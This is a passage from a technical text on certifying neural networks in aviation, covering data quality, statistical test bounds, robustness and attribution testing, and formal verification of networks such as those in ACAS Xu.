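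The researchers checked the photographs with Cleanlab, a tool that flags a label when a trained model predicts a different one with high confidence. It flagged three labels, but when the researchers looked at the pictures, all three labels were right and the model had missed some damage. The model had been trained on those same labels, so this was hardly a fair test, and the consortium drew no conclusion about the data from it.

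### Completeness

EASA calls a data set complete if it covers the whole ODD well enough for the intended use. One way to check this is to divide the ODD into boxes, one for each combination of ranges, and count the images in each. The camera's four conditions, with five ranges each, make 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 boxes, so 10,000 images give an average of 16 per box.

That average is reassuring only if the images are spread evenly, and they rarely are. Suppose that for each condition, one range accounts for 5% of the images and the other four share the rest equally, and that the conditions vary independently. The expected numbers are then as follows.

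| Conditions in their rare range | Combinations | Average images in each | Expected empty combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 31.8 | 0 |
| One | 256 | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| Two | 96 | 1.4 | 23.4 |
| Three | 16 | 0.3 | 11.9 |
| All four | 1 | 0.06 | 0.9 |
| Total | 625 | 16 | about 37 |

About 37 combinations would have no images, and these would be the unusual ones, such as a distant aircraft low over a town in haze at sunset. Some of the empty combinations may be physically impossible or excluded by the ODD. The developers should list those separately, with reasons, before they look at the counts.

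Counting the examples of each condition works only if someone has recorded that condition. In the speech case, the MLEAP Consortium looked for combinations of speakers' gender, role and accent with little data, and found too few women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents. But many recordings gave the role as "unknown", and the researchers had to guess what the role codes meant. The photographs of aircraft skin were supposed to cover both indoor and outdoor inspection, but nobody could count how many there were of each because nobody had recorded where they were taken.

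For images, the consortium also tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images differ most and plots each image along the first two. Empty areas in the plot may reveal gaps in the data. The images of dents filled their region fairly evenly, while those of lightning strikes formed one tight cluster and some sparsely scattered points. The plot could not show whether the scattered points came from a few unusual images or from a wide variety of strikes that the data barely covered.

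### Representativeness

A complete data set can still have the wrong proportions. EASA calls a data set representative when its main characteristics are distributed much as they will be in use, and names several standard statistical tests for checking this. The chi-square test suits conditions that fall into separate categories. For example, developers could compare how often each background occurs in flight logs with how often it occurs in 1,000 test images.

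| Background | Expected images | Actual images | (Actual − expected)² ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 300 | 420 | 48.0 |
| Broken cloud | 300 | 260 | 5.3 |
| Overcast | 150 | 130 | 2.7 |
| Countryside | 200 | 160 | 8.0 |
| Town or water | 50 | 30 | 8.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 72.0 |

With five categories, chance alone would give a total above 9.5 about one time in twenty, so 72 is strong evidence that the proportions are wrong. Most of the excess comes from clear sky, which is probably the easiest background. For a continuous quantity such as distance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of images up to each distance with the expected share and takes the largest difference.

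Both tests assume that the images are independent. A thousand frames from ten flights would probably fail even if the flights were typical, because each flight adds a hundred frames with nearly the same background. A very small set may pass because it has too few images to reveal a difference. The tests also require expected shares, and a new kind of system may have no flight logs from which to estimate them.

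Completeness conflicts with representativeness because developers have to collect extra images of rare cases before a network can learn them. The MLEAP Consortium acknowledges this trade-off, which its speech case illustrates. Women made 5.6% of the pilots' recordings, close to their share of about 5% of pilots, but they made 49.5% of the controllers' recordings, compared with a reference figure of 20%. This was inadequate representation by the method's criterion. However, the extra recordings seem unlikely to make the system worse at understanding female controllers. They could distort an average error rate, but the developers can correct that by weighting each group by its real share.

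The choice of ranges can also determine the result. For ACAS Xu, the researchers divided the distances between aircraft into four risk classes and found 95% of the data in the "safe" class, beyond 2,000 feet, and none between 1,000 and 2,000 feet. They attributed this to their choice of classes but kept it, because the method requires experts to set the classes without looking at the data. The same rule would help the camera's developers, because if they may move the limit for "low sun" from 10° to 15° after finding an empty box, they can make almost any collection look complete.

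### Independence of the test data

For safety-related uses, EASA wants the final test set to share no data points with the sets used for training and for adjusting the design, though it may accept some overlap where little is at stake. This wording needs care with video, because two consecutive frames are different data points but show the same glider in front of the same cloud, a thirtieth of a second apart.

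Suppose the camera's 10,000 images come from 50 flights, each with one encounter of 200 frames. If a program randomly assigns a fifth of the frames to the test set, almost every flight will have frames in both the training and test sets. A network that has only memorised each cloud could then score very well. The remedy is to assign whole flights, and preferably whole days, to one set or the other, because flights on the same afternoon share the light, the weather and often the target aircraft.

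These frames also make the earlier count misleading. At 30 frames per second, an encounter lasts less than seven seconds. In that time the distance changes by less than 700 metres, and the sun and the visibility stay the same. Even if the background changes once, a flight can cover at most six combinations. Fifty flights therefore cover no more than 300 of the 625 combinations and leave at least 325 empty, although the average is still 16 images per combination. The developers should therefore count encounters as well as images.

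Software that finds near-identical pictures also helps here. Among the 3,659 training images of dents, Cleanlab found no exact copies but 143 near-duplicates. The MLEAP Consortium was more worried about the lightning-strike images, where two of the 28 training images were near-duplicates. The lightning-strike test set had only three images, so even if it had been perfectly separated from the training set, there would have been very little to test with.

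### Simulated images

Simulation can help fill the empty combinations. A program can place a white glider in front of a white cloud at exactly 2.3 km, as often as the developers like, and the distance label is correct because the program set the distance. EASA accepts simulated data as a supplement where real data are incomplete or unrepresentative. For the final test, it prefers real data, with simulated data added where appropriate, for example at the limits of what the aircraft can safely do.

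It makes an exception for networks that imitate a detailed computer model, and allows all their test data to come from that model. The ACAS Xu network seems to be a similar case, because it replaces 2 gigabytes of tables that define the right answers.

A camera has no such tables. Its simulated images are useful only if the network responds to them as it does to real ones. Developers could test this by flying 200 encounters, recreating them in the simulator and comparing the results. If the network missed 4% of the simulated aircraft and 12% of the real ones, good results in the simulator would be weak evidence of how it performs in flight. The simulator may draw the edge of a wing too sharply, for instance, and the network may have learned to look for that sharp edge. Even if the results matched in ordinary weather, the simulated haze might still be unrealistic. Developers probably want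 to simulate haze because they have few real images of it, which also leaves them little to compare the simulation with.

Augmentation, which takes less work, alters real pictures by rotating, flipping or cropping them. The MLEAP Consortium added 20 altered versions of each lightning picture and five of each dent picture. The lightning strikes then filled their part of the plot much more evenly, which suggested better coverage. The pattern of the dents changed considerably, which may mean that the altered pictures were less representative than the originals. The consortium also measured entropy, roughly the amount of variety in an image, and concluded that augmentation mostly spread the existing information around. This is unsurprising, since 20 altered copies of a photograph still show the same lightning strikes.

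### Conditions that nobody wrote down

All these checks rely on the conditions in the ODD, but the network may be responding to something else. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an aircraft-detection network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images showed the Robinson R66, whose rotor sits on a tapering, cone-like pylon. A table of the images by distance, light, weather and background could have had every cell filled without revealing that the network had learned to look for triangles.

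The small network that warned about dirt had the same kind of gap. If every training image comes from a clean lens, the data can fill all 625 combinations and still contain no dirt. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, define a model's ODD as an abstract description of its input space. Here the input is a whole camera image, and four conditions describe very little of it. Nobody can list every possible background, so EASA suggests methods that work on the images themselves, such as a second program that estimates whether a data set comes from the intended conditions.

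Such methods are still weak. The MLEAP Consortium examined which neurons the lightning test images activated and took the result as a hint that the data sets represented the problem well, but three test images are little evidence for that. After reviewing more than 80 publications and trying the most promising methods, the consortium concluded that the management of data quality has "a low degree of maturity" and that no single method is enough. It recommends combining several, some before training and some after. As a first step, it would ask developers to document whether they have ensured that the data are complete and representative, which method they used and why they chose it, so that experts can judge the reasoning.

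Defining the ODD therefore depends heavily on people who know the conditions in which cameras operate. A maintenance engineer would probably have thought of dirt on the lens. Adding the state of the lens to the ODD, with five ranges from clean to badly smeared, raises the number of combinations from 625 to 3,125, so the same 10,000 images average 3.2 per combination.

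## Testing for correct results and unintended behaviour

Developers have to decide what to measure before they run the final test. The MLEAP Consortium trained several networks to find lightning strikes in photographs of aircraft skin. One of them reached 98% accuracy, above the 95% target, but missed some of the strikes. According to the consortium, undamaged skin was far more common than damage, so a network could score well by correctly identifying the undamaged parts.

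The useful measures for the traffic camera come from its requirement. They are the share of approaching aircraft that trigger a warning with at least 15 seconds left and the number of false warnings per flying hour. A held-out test estimates both by running the frozen model on encounters not used in its development. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), the assurance of a neural network often relies on this test alone in practice.

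### What a test without failures supports

Suppose the camera warns in time in all n encounters of the test. Its real miss rate may still be above zero, because a network that misses one aircraft in 500 will often get through 100 encounters without a miss. If p is the real chance of a miss and the encounters are independent, the chance of passing all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developers want the largest p that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time:

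(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 3,000 encounters and no misses, the developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below one in 1,000. To say the same of a miss rate of one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 encounters with no misses. If the aircraft met one other aircraft per flying hour, that would take 34 years of non-stop flying.

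A single miss raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, so one miss in 3,000 encounters supports only the claim that the model misses at most about one encounter in 630. The developers can't repair the model after that miss and count the other 2,999 encounters as a test with no misses, because the repair changes the model and those encounters tested the old version.

The camera's 95% requirement is much easier to support, since 59 successes in a row are enough (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). Aviation already accepts this kind of reasoning for landing in poor visibility. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a European certification standard under which an applicant can use at least 46 successful approaches to show compliance at a 90% confidence level. By the formula above, 46 successes support a success rate of about 95%. The approaches must also cover a range of aircraft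 weights, wind speeds and ground stations, because the bound applies only to conditions like those in the test, in similar proportions.

The bound also assumes that the developers chose the model before they saw the test results. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, warn that evaluating several models on the test set can invalidate the guarantees unless the developers carefully control the process. Suppose 20 candidate models each miss 5% of aircraft, their errors are unrelated, and the team tests each on 1,000 encounters. The best result will typically be a miss rate of about 3.7%, by luck alone, and the model that achieved it will still miss 5% in service.

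### Ten thousand frames from fifty encounters

The camera's 10,000 images come from 50 encounters of 200 frames each. If the network makes no mistake on any of them, the rule seems to give a bound of 0.03%. But a network that finds a glider in one frame will probably find it in the next, so the second frame adds little evidence. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

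where N is the number of frames, m is the number of frames in each encounter, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same encounter.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of trials | Approximate upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 478 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 3% |
| 1 | 50 | 6% |

Even a weak correlation removes most of the apparent evidence. If a test produces no failures, all its results are the same and ρ cannot be measured, so the cautious choice is to count encounters.

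Encounters can also be linked, for instance when they all take place near the same airport. The same problem arises in vision-based landing, where a network finds the runway in a camera image, because images of the same runway can be linked. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) therefore splits the data at random by runway, keeping all the data for each runway together. Its results should carry over to runways that the network has never seen, but only in clear daylight with the whole runway in view, because its ODD excludes all other conditions.

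Many landing studies can't be judged this way. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents new data sets for the same task, finds that earlier work typically relies on private data or a single simulator and rarely describes its data set or ODD in detail. Readers therefore can't work out how many independent trials are behind a reported success rate.

### Bounds calculated from theory

A generalisation bound is a limit on how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data. The simplest form is calculated from only the size of the network and the number of training examples, so it seems to offer a guarantee without a large test.

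The derivation starts with one model, fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, puts the chance that its error rate on n random examples is too low by more than ε at no more than e^(−2nε²). Training, however, picks a model after seeing the examples, so the limit has to hold for every model that training could have picked. If there are M of them, the chance that any one is off by more than ε is at most M × e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% gives

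ε = √((ln M + 3) ÷ 2n)

A network with W weights of 32 bits each can take 2^(32W) different forms, so M is 2^(32W) and ln M is about 22W. Each of the consortium's networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, has about 13,000 weights and over 13 million training examples, so ε is about 0.1. The network for finding dents has 7 million weights and about 3,700 training images, so ε is about 145. Specialists call this second bound vacuous, meaning that it rules out nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

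The MLEAP Consortium tried more refined bounds, some of which use the values of the trained weights. It could calculate four of them for all three of its aviation cases:

| Case | Weights | Lowest bound after training | Highest bound after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dents in aircraft skin | 7 million | 15 | 4,642 |
| Radio speech | 310 million | 7 | 16,425 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 per network | 0.008 | 0.1 |

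The bounds were useful only for ACAS Xu, where the developers need them least because they can compare the network with every entry in the tables it replaces. Even there, a small average error doesn't rule out wrong commands. The network scores each possible manoeuvre, and the drone carries out the one with the lowest score. Two manoeuvres' scores can differ by only 1%, so a slight error can make the drone choose the wrong one. The consortium estimated that a tight bound for the larger networks would require more than a billion training examples.

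It also tested whether making a network smaller improved the bounds, using FashionMNIST, a public set of small clothing pictures. Cutting the network from 8.3 million weights to 425,000 brought two of nine bounds below 1 and lowered accuracy on the test pictures from 91% to 89%. One of those two bounds was 0.8. Added to the training loss, it still allowed the network to give the right answer a typical probability as low as 37%.

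Conformal prediction is a more practical alternative because it needs only a modest set of extra labelled images. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies it to several networks that draw a box around the runway. In outline, the developers take, say, 199 new images and measure how far each predicted box would have to grow to contain the whole runway. They then enlarge every later box by the 180th smallest of these margins. If later images come from the same conditions, the enlarged box will contain the whole runway at least 90% of the time.

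That 90% is an average over all images, so the rate could be 98% at noon and 60% at sunset. An inaccurate network can also reach 90% with boxes too large to be useful for landing.

### Results by condition

Breaking the results down by the conditions in the ODD reveals failures that don't show up in the average. Suppose the camera warns in time in 1,920 of 2,000 encounters, or 96%, which meets the requirement. In the 100 encounters with the sun below 10°, it warns in time in only 70, which falls far short.

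The MLEAP Consortium found that a speech recognition network, which Airbus had trained on recordings from French airports, missed its target word error rate of 10% on samples from a public set of air traffic controllers' speech. The average error rate was 91% for German accents, 90% for Swiss French and 88% for Swiss German. The samples differed from the training data in more than accent, so accent may not be the only cause of the errors.

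Plotting a network's outputs can reveal unexpected behaviour that a high average score can hide. For ACAS Xu, the consortium simulated two drones flying in opposite directions and coloured a map by the command the network gave for each position of the other drone. Most of the map made sense, but for some distant positions to the right, the network commanded a sharp turn where the original table calls for a gentle one. The consortium left the cause for further analysis.

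Small groups also produce false alarms. The camera's ODD has 625 combinations of conditions. If the developers test 20 independent encounters in each, and the real miss rate is 5% everywhere, about ten combinations will show a miss rate of 20% or more by chance. A bad result in one combination is therefore a reason to collect new encounters there before changing the model. Proving 95% separately in every combination would take at least 625 × 59, or 36,875 encounters. Proving it for each single range, such as "sun below 10°", takes far fewer, because each encounter counts towards a range for distance, light, weather and background at the same time.

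Ordinary statistics software can do all this. Agogino and colleagues describe a NASA tool, SYSAI, that uses statistical models to analyse performance and robustness and to locate the boundaries of a system's safe region. They deliberately leave open how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality. Breaking down the results also can't reveal a weakness linked to a condition nobody recorded, such as the state of the lens.

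### Disturbance tests

In a disturbance test, developers alter the test inputs by a known amount and measure how quickly the results get worse. The MLEAP Consortium did this with 522 photographs of aircraft skin and a network for detecting two classes of dent. The consortium applied blur, sideways and vertical motion blur, random noise and extra brightness, each in steps from 0 to 9.

The network's average precision, which accounts for both missed dents and false detections, was poor for the first class of dent at most levels of ordinary blur. For the second class, it fell sharply and then settled at around 30%. The network failed on both classes when motion blur was added or brightness was changed. The consortium suggested that the training set was unbalanced or that one class was harder to learn.

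It also sped up 3,595 radio recordings in steps of 5%. Two speech networks gave fairly good results until the recordings were about a quarter shorter. Beyond that, one network's results got worse faster than the other's.

These results are hard to use without knowing which levels of disturbance occur in service. The camera's developers could measure the blur that engine vibration causes in flight and require the network to perform acceptably with that much blur, plus some margin. Open-source libraries such as Albumentations can produce the altered images. The test covers only the disturbances and strengths that someone chose, whereas a proof, where possible, covers every disturbance within a stated limit.

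EASA also wants evidence that the training is stable, meaning that a small change in the training data leads to a similar model. The consortium checked this by removing data and training again. On a public set of heart recordings, removing a single example changed the accuracy on test data by around 10%. Training again on the same data with a different random start can also change the result, so developers need to measure that effect before they attribute the change to the missing example. For the dent network, the consortium could discard over 60% of the images used in the last stage of training and still get about the same accuracy, roughly 55%, for one class.

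The project could not run the check on the large speech networks because they did not fit in the memory of its graphics card, and training one once on ordinary processors would have taken an estimated 2,000 days. An inspector repeating the check would need access to the applicant's computers or to equally expensive ones.

In the *MLEAP* executive summary, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues rate statistical methods as suitable for checking the stability of training and exploring unusual cases. They consider expert-led trials an option for a few specific catastrophic scenarios, but would trust them less for general conclusions about stability.

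### Generated tests

A program can search for failures much faster than people can think of them. One method uses slopes, as training does, but changes the input instead of the weights. After its training step, the small traffic camera gives the approaching aircraft a score of 0.553, just above the warning threshold of 0.5. The slope of that score is 0.44 for contrast and 0.73 for growth, so lowering both inputs by 0.046 takes the score just below 0.5 and turns off the warning. A random change of the same size would often leave the warning on, because the effects of the two inputs can cancel out. Free libraries such as Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox run this kind of search on images with millions of pixels.

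The resulting images may never occur in flight, so developers also search for failures in a simulator. A program varies the distance, the sun's height and the type of aircraft, keeps the scenes in which the network did worst, and tries similar ones. VerifAI, from the University of California, Berkeley, is one tool for this. The search might find that the network fails to detect white gliders at 2.1 km when the sun is 8° above the horizon, a combination for which there are no real images.

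Either search needs the correct answer for each input, which a simulator supplies. For real images, the 2017 DeepXplore study compared several networks built for the same task and altered each image until their outputs differed. This method needs no new labels, but it misses any mistake that all the networks share. None of these searches is likely to find a backdoor, because the attacker chooses a trigger that is hard to hit by accident.

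AI agents that write and run their own code can now do much of this work, including setting up the scenes, running the search and grouping the failures. Even an unreliable agent can be useful, because an engineer can confirm a failure it reports by running the input again. But if the agent finds nothing, the developers learn very little unless they have evidence that it would have found the kind of failure they were looking for. To get that evidence, they could plant known weaknesses in a copy of the model and count how many the agent finds.

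Failures in generated scenes also don't belong in the calculation of a miss rate, because the program searched for scenes that cause failures. A model that fails in 400 of 10,000 generated scenes may fail far less often in normal flying. Developers can use these failures to improve the model, but they then need new scenes to test it.

### Neuron coverage

A search needs a rule for when to stop. Researchers proposed neuron coverage, by analogy with structural coverage. Under this rule, test generation continues until nearly every neuron has been strongly active at least once. DeepXplore measured low neuron coverage in ordinary tests, which made the idea attractive.

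For example, after the small traffic camera's training step, the image of the approaching aircraft activates both neurons, so that one test gives 100% neuron coverage. The speck of dirt causes the false warning, but it activates only the first neuron, so adding it to the tests would not increase the coverage. The false warning comes from the strength of the first neuron's response and the output weight applied to it, and neuron coverage does not measure either of these.

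The result also depends on the threshold above which a unit counts as active. When the MLEAP Consortium examined the network for lightning strikes, almost all the units in a middle layer were active at a threshold of 0.1. At 0.55, most of the first half of the network was inactive, and at 0.85 only three units in the last layer remained active. The consortium found no single threshold suitable and recommended comparing several. Luettig and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage has proven ineffective, citing studies in which covering neurons did not cover a network's behaviour the way covering lines of code covers a program's.

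### Attribution maps

Attribution divides a network's output among its inputs to indicate which mattered most. For the small traffic camera, each input's share is its value multiplied by the slope of the score with respect to that input, and the shares add up exactly to the score.

| Input | From contrast | From growth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching aircraft | 0.262 | 0.291 | 0.553 |
| Speck of dirt | 0.493 | 0.028 | 0.521 |

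Growth, which is a sign of an approaching aircraft, accounted for more than half of the correct warning but only 5% of the false one. An engineer who saw this would know to fix the network's tendency to warn about strong contrast alone. For a camera image, the method gives each pixel a value and displays the values as a coloured map over the image. SHAP and LIME are widely used tools of this kind, and the Captum library offers several methods for networks built with PyTorch.

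The MLEAP Consortium used Saimple, a commercial tool from one of its members, Numalis. In one photograph, the network marked three areas as dents. Saimple's map for the third had a very different shape from the map for the first, and it highlighted pixels with no particular connection to the damage. The network also gave the third a much lower confidence score, about 0.45 compared with 0.93 for the first. The consortium took this as a sign of either a false detection or a kind of dent that the network handled badly.

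The maps were much harder to read for speech. When the network transcribed "minimum climb speed", each word depended partly on sound from elsewhere in the recording. That may be harmless, because the network is designed to use context. The consortium conceded that it could not yet interpret these results properly.

Each map explains one output, and an engineer can't study 10,000 maps. Luettig and colleagues add that methods which summarise the whole model can miss its behaviour in extreme cases, and that rankings of the most important inputs can vary considerably with the model's complexity. A map also shows where the network responded but not why. If the coloured area covers a helicopter's rotor, the network may have recognised a rotor or only a triangle. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* tries to get closer to the reason by examining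 the features that a runway-finding network computes between input and output.

### Tests for irrelevant cues

A paired test can show whether a network relies on a suspected cue, such as the triangular shape that caused a traffic cone to be classified as a helicopter. The developers take a set of images, change only that cue, and compare the network's results for the original and changed versions of each image.

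To test the camera, testers might add a speck of dirt to each of 500 pictures of empty sky. Suppose the original pictures cause three false warnings and the altered ones cause 41, because the dirt removes two warnings and adds 40. If dirt made warnings neither more nor less likely, it would add about as many as it removed, and a split of 40 to 2 would be almost impossible by chance. Testers can also remove a cue that should matter. If the camera still reports an aircraft after they paint the aircraft out, the network is responding to something else in the picture.

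Developers can edit a few pictures in any image editor or produce thousands with image-generating AI. However, the network may react to a faint edge around the added speck rather than to the speck itself. Developers can check for this by pasting in a patch of plain sky in the same way, which should not change the network's output.

The main weakness is that somebody has to think of the cue first. Attribution maps and a review of the errors are the best sources of candidate cues. When the MLEAP Consortium reviewed its dent detector's errors, it noticed that the network mistook some shadows for dents, and it proposed adding training pictures that contain both shadows and real damage.

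### Showing that side effects are harmless

These methods find some unintended responses, but no list of such responses will be complete, so an applicant still has to argue that the rest are acceptable. Luettig and colleagues tried to make that argument for ADIMA, an experimental system that recognises which device someone has connected to an aircraft computer. It measures the voltage at a series of currents and identifies four colours of LED from the shape of the resulting curve. The intended uses range from cabin lighting, at level D, to emergency lighting, at level A. If ADIMA mistook another device for a lamp, driving it as one might start a fire.

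The training and validation data consisted of 1,600 curves from 20 LEDs of each colour, each measured 20 times. The classifier, the network that names the colour, got all of them right. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team picked curves at random for training and validation, so curves from the same LED probably appeared in both sets. Even if all the curves had been independent of training, 80 LEDs without an error would only support the claim that the error rate is below about 4%.

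The classifier then failed on every motor and every empty socket, giving each one an LED colour, mostly with 100% confidence. On artificially aged LEDs it was right 83.3% of the time. The team had therefore placed a second network in front of it, an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. Unfamiliar inputs come out badly distorted, and the system rejects them. The autoencoder caught the motors and the empty sockets. It classed 14% of the new LEDs as aged and 16.5% of the aged ones as new, which the team accepted because an aged LED still lights up.

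The project did not cover 13 of EASA's objectives, seven of which do not apply at level D. The gaps included generalisation guarantees and training stability, which the MLEAP Consortium also had trouble with. The project excluded the objectives on explainability and human factors because no crew member interacts with the system.

They also tried a different framework, the Overarching Properties, which a working group developed with NASA and the FAA. It replaces a long list of objectives with three properties that an applicant must argue for:

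- **Intent:** the written description of the behaviour is correct and complete compared with what people actually want.
- **Correctness:** the system does what that description requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the description does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Innocuity, the property that deals with side effects, allows some of them. No separate part of a network produces its unwanted responses, so the argument for innocuity has to be about the responses themselves. The camera's makers would have to show that warnings about dirt, birds and traffic cones are too rare or too brief to matter. For example, they could add ordinary software to drop any warning that stays at the same point on the lens while the aircraft turns, and show that this doesn't suppress warnings about real aircraft.

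For ADIMA, the authors listed the possible causes of unintended behaviour: instability, poor generalisation, unfamiliar inputs, conditions that change over time, and gaps in the data or the ODD. They dealt with most of these through requirements and the autoencoder. For the rest, they called for tests with added noise, an analysis of which inputs the model is sensitive to, and an explanation for every outlier.

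They then identified where their own argument failed. They could not show that the ODD was complete, had no measure of how much test data was enough, and could not be sure they had listed every cause. Their tests at different temperatures included a green LED of another type, whose curve resembled that of a blue one. The classifier labelled it blue, and the autoencoder did not flag it because the curve was normal for a blue LED.

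## Proving properties of a network

Testing checks a finite number of inputs, while formal verification covers every input in a chosen region, including ones nobody would think to try. An engineer chooses the region and states a property that the output must have throughout it. A program called a verifier then looks for either a proof that the property holds across the region or a counterexample, which is an input in the region that breaks it.

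For the small traffic camera, the region could be every spot whose contrast and growth are both at least 0.5. The property could be that every spot in this region scores above the warning threshold of 0.5. Testing could not cover all of these spots, but the property can be proved in a few lines of arithmetic.

### A proof by hand

An even simpler network is enough to explain the two main techniques. It has two neurons and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. The step that replaces a negative sum with zero is usually called ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit".

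h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. *Bound propagation* computes a range for each value in the network, working from the inputs to the output. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. ReLU sets negative values to 0, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, as does h₂. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2. This range is correct, but it includes values above 1, so it doesn't show whether y can exceed 1.

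The range is too wide because the calculation allows h₁ and h₂ to be 1 at the same time. But h₁ reaches 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and then h₂ is 0. Plain ranges show how large each neuron's output can be, but not which values can occur together.

Splitting the problem into two cases removes the difficulty. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second neuron gives zero and y is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1 − 0 = 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first neuron gives zero and y is x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. Every input falls into one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1.

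*Branch and bound* automates this. The verifier calculates bounds for the whole region. If they don't prove or disprove the property, it splits the region, or treats the two possible states of one neuron as separate cases, and calculates tighter bounds for each part. It continues until it has proved the property for every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. If the property had been that y never exceeds 0.9, the verifier would soon have found the counterexample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.

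Tighter bounds mean fewer splits, so many verifiers use straight lines as bounds instead of plain ranges. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1) ÷ 2. Therefore h₁ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1) ÷ 2 and h₂ is at most (x₂ − x₁ + 1) ÷ 2. When we add these bounds, the inputs cancel and leave y ≤ 1 without any splits. In larger networks, the small gaps between the lines and the true values build up from layer to layer, so the verifier usually still has to split.

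Plain ranges are enough to prove the traffic camera's property. When contrast and growth are both between 0.5 and 1, the first neuron gives at least 1.015 × 0.5 + 0.510 × 0.5 = 0.7625, and the second gives at least −0.494 × 1 + 2.004 × 0.5 = 0.508. The score is therefore at least 0.540 × 0.7625 + 0.225 × 0.508, or about 0.526, so the camera warns about every spot in the region. The speck of dirt from the training example disproves a second property, that the camera never warns when growth is 0.1 or less. That property becomes true if the region also limits contrast to at most 0.7.

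*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the two qualities that matter most in a verifier. A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property as true. Plain ranges are sound but incomplete, as the first attempt at y ≤ 1 showed. Branch and bound can be both sound and complete for networks built from ReLUs, given exact arithmetic and unlimited time. Real verifiers have inexact arithmetic and limited time, so they often return "unknown".

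### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

Much of this field developed around ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Certified aircraft hardware might not have had enough memory for its 2-gigabyte lookup table, so the developers tried replacing the table with 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and it scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

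Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered this insufficient for networks, which can behave differently at points between the tested ones. Their verifier, also called Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It starts with values that may break some of the network's rules and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only after five repairs to the same neuron. The neuron outputs zero in one case and passes on its sum in the other.

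With 300 ReLUs in each network, a program that tried every combination of states would face 2³⁰⁰ cases. In practice, splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often fixed the states of all the others. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit (low scores are good) | 45 | Held on 41, no answer on 4 |
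| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held on 1, violated by 35 |
| 3 and 4. With the other aircraft directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Held on all |
| 5. If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Held |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
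| 8. With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advisory, the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

The two properties were violated for different reasons. For property 8, the verifier found an input where the network disagreed with the table. Signs of this fault had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 itself was wrong. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep advising a turn even when the other aircraft is far away, which turned out to be acceptable. A counterexample needs the same review as a failed test, because the written requirement may be wrong.

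The proofs were slow, and property 1 alone took about 110 hours of computing. The same properties are now a standard exercise in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network. The property held in 139 of them and failed in 47. The French tool PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 problems, which appear to be property 1 on each network. It ran on a computer with a modern graphics processor, so better methods account for only part of the gain.

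### The Boeing network and other aviation cases

The developers of ACAS Xu had a table of right answers, which most projects lack. Cofer and two colleagues had no such table when they used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to check a Boeing network that steers one aircraft around another. The network had learned by trial and error in a simulator, and it had already flown in a controlled test with two small aeroplanes, where a separate backup planner could take over.

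Cofer reported in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that the network always turned away, as intended, when the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. But it could fail to turn away when another aircraft was approaching at exactly the minimum permitted distance.

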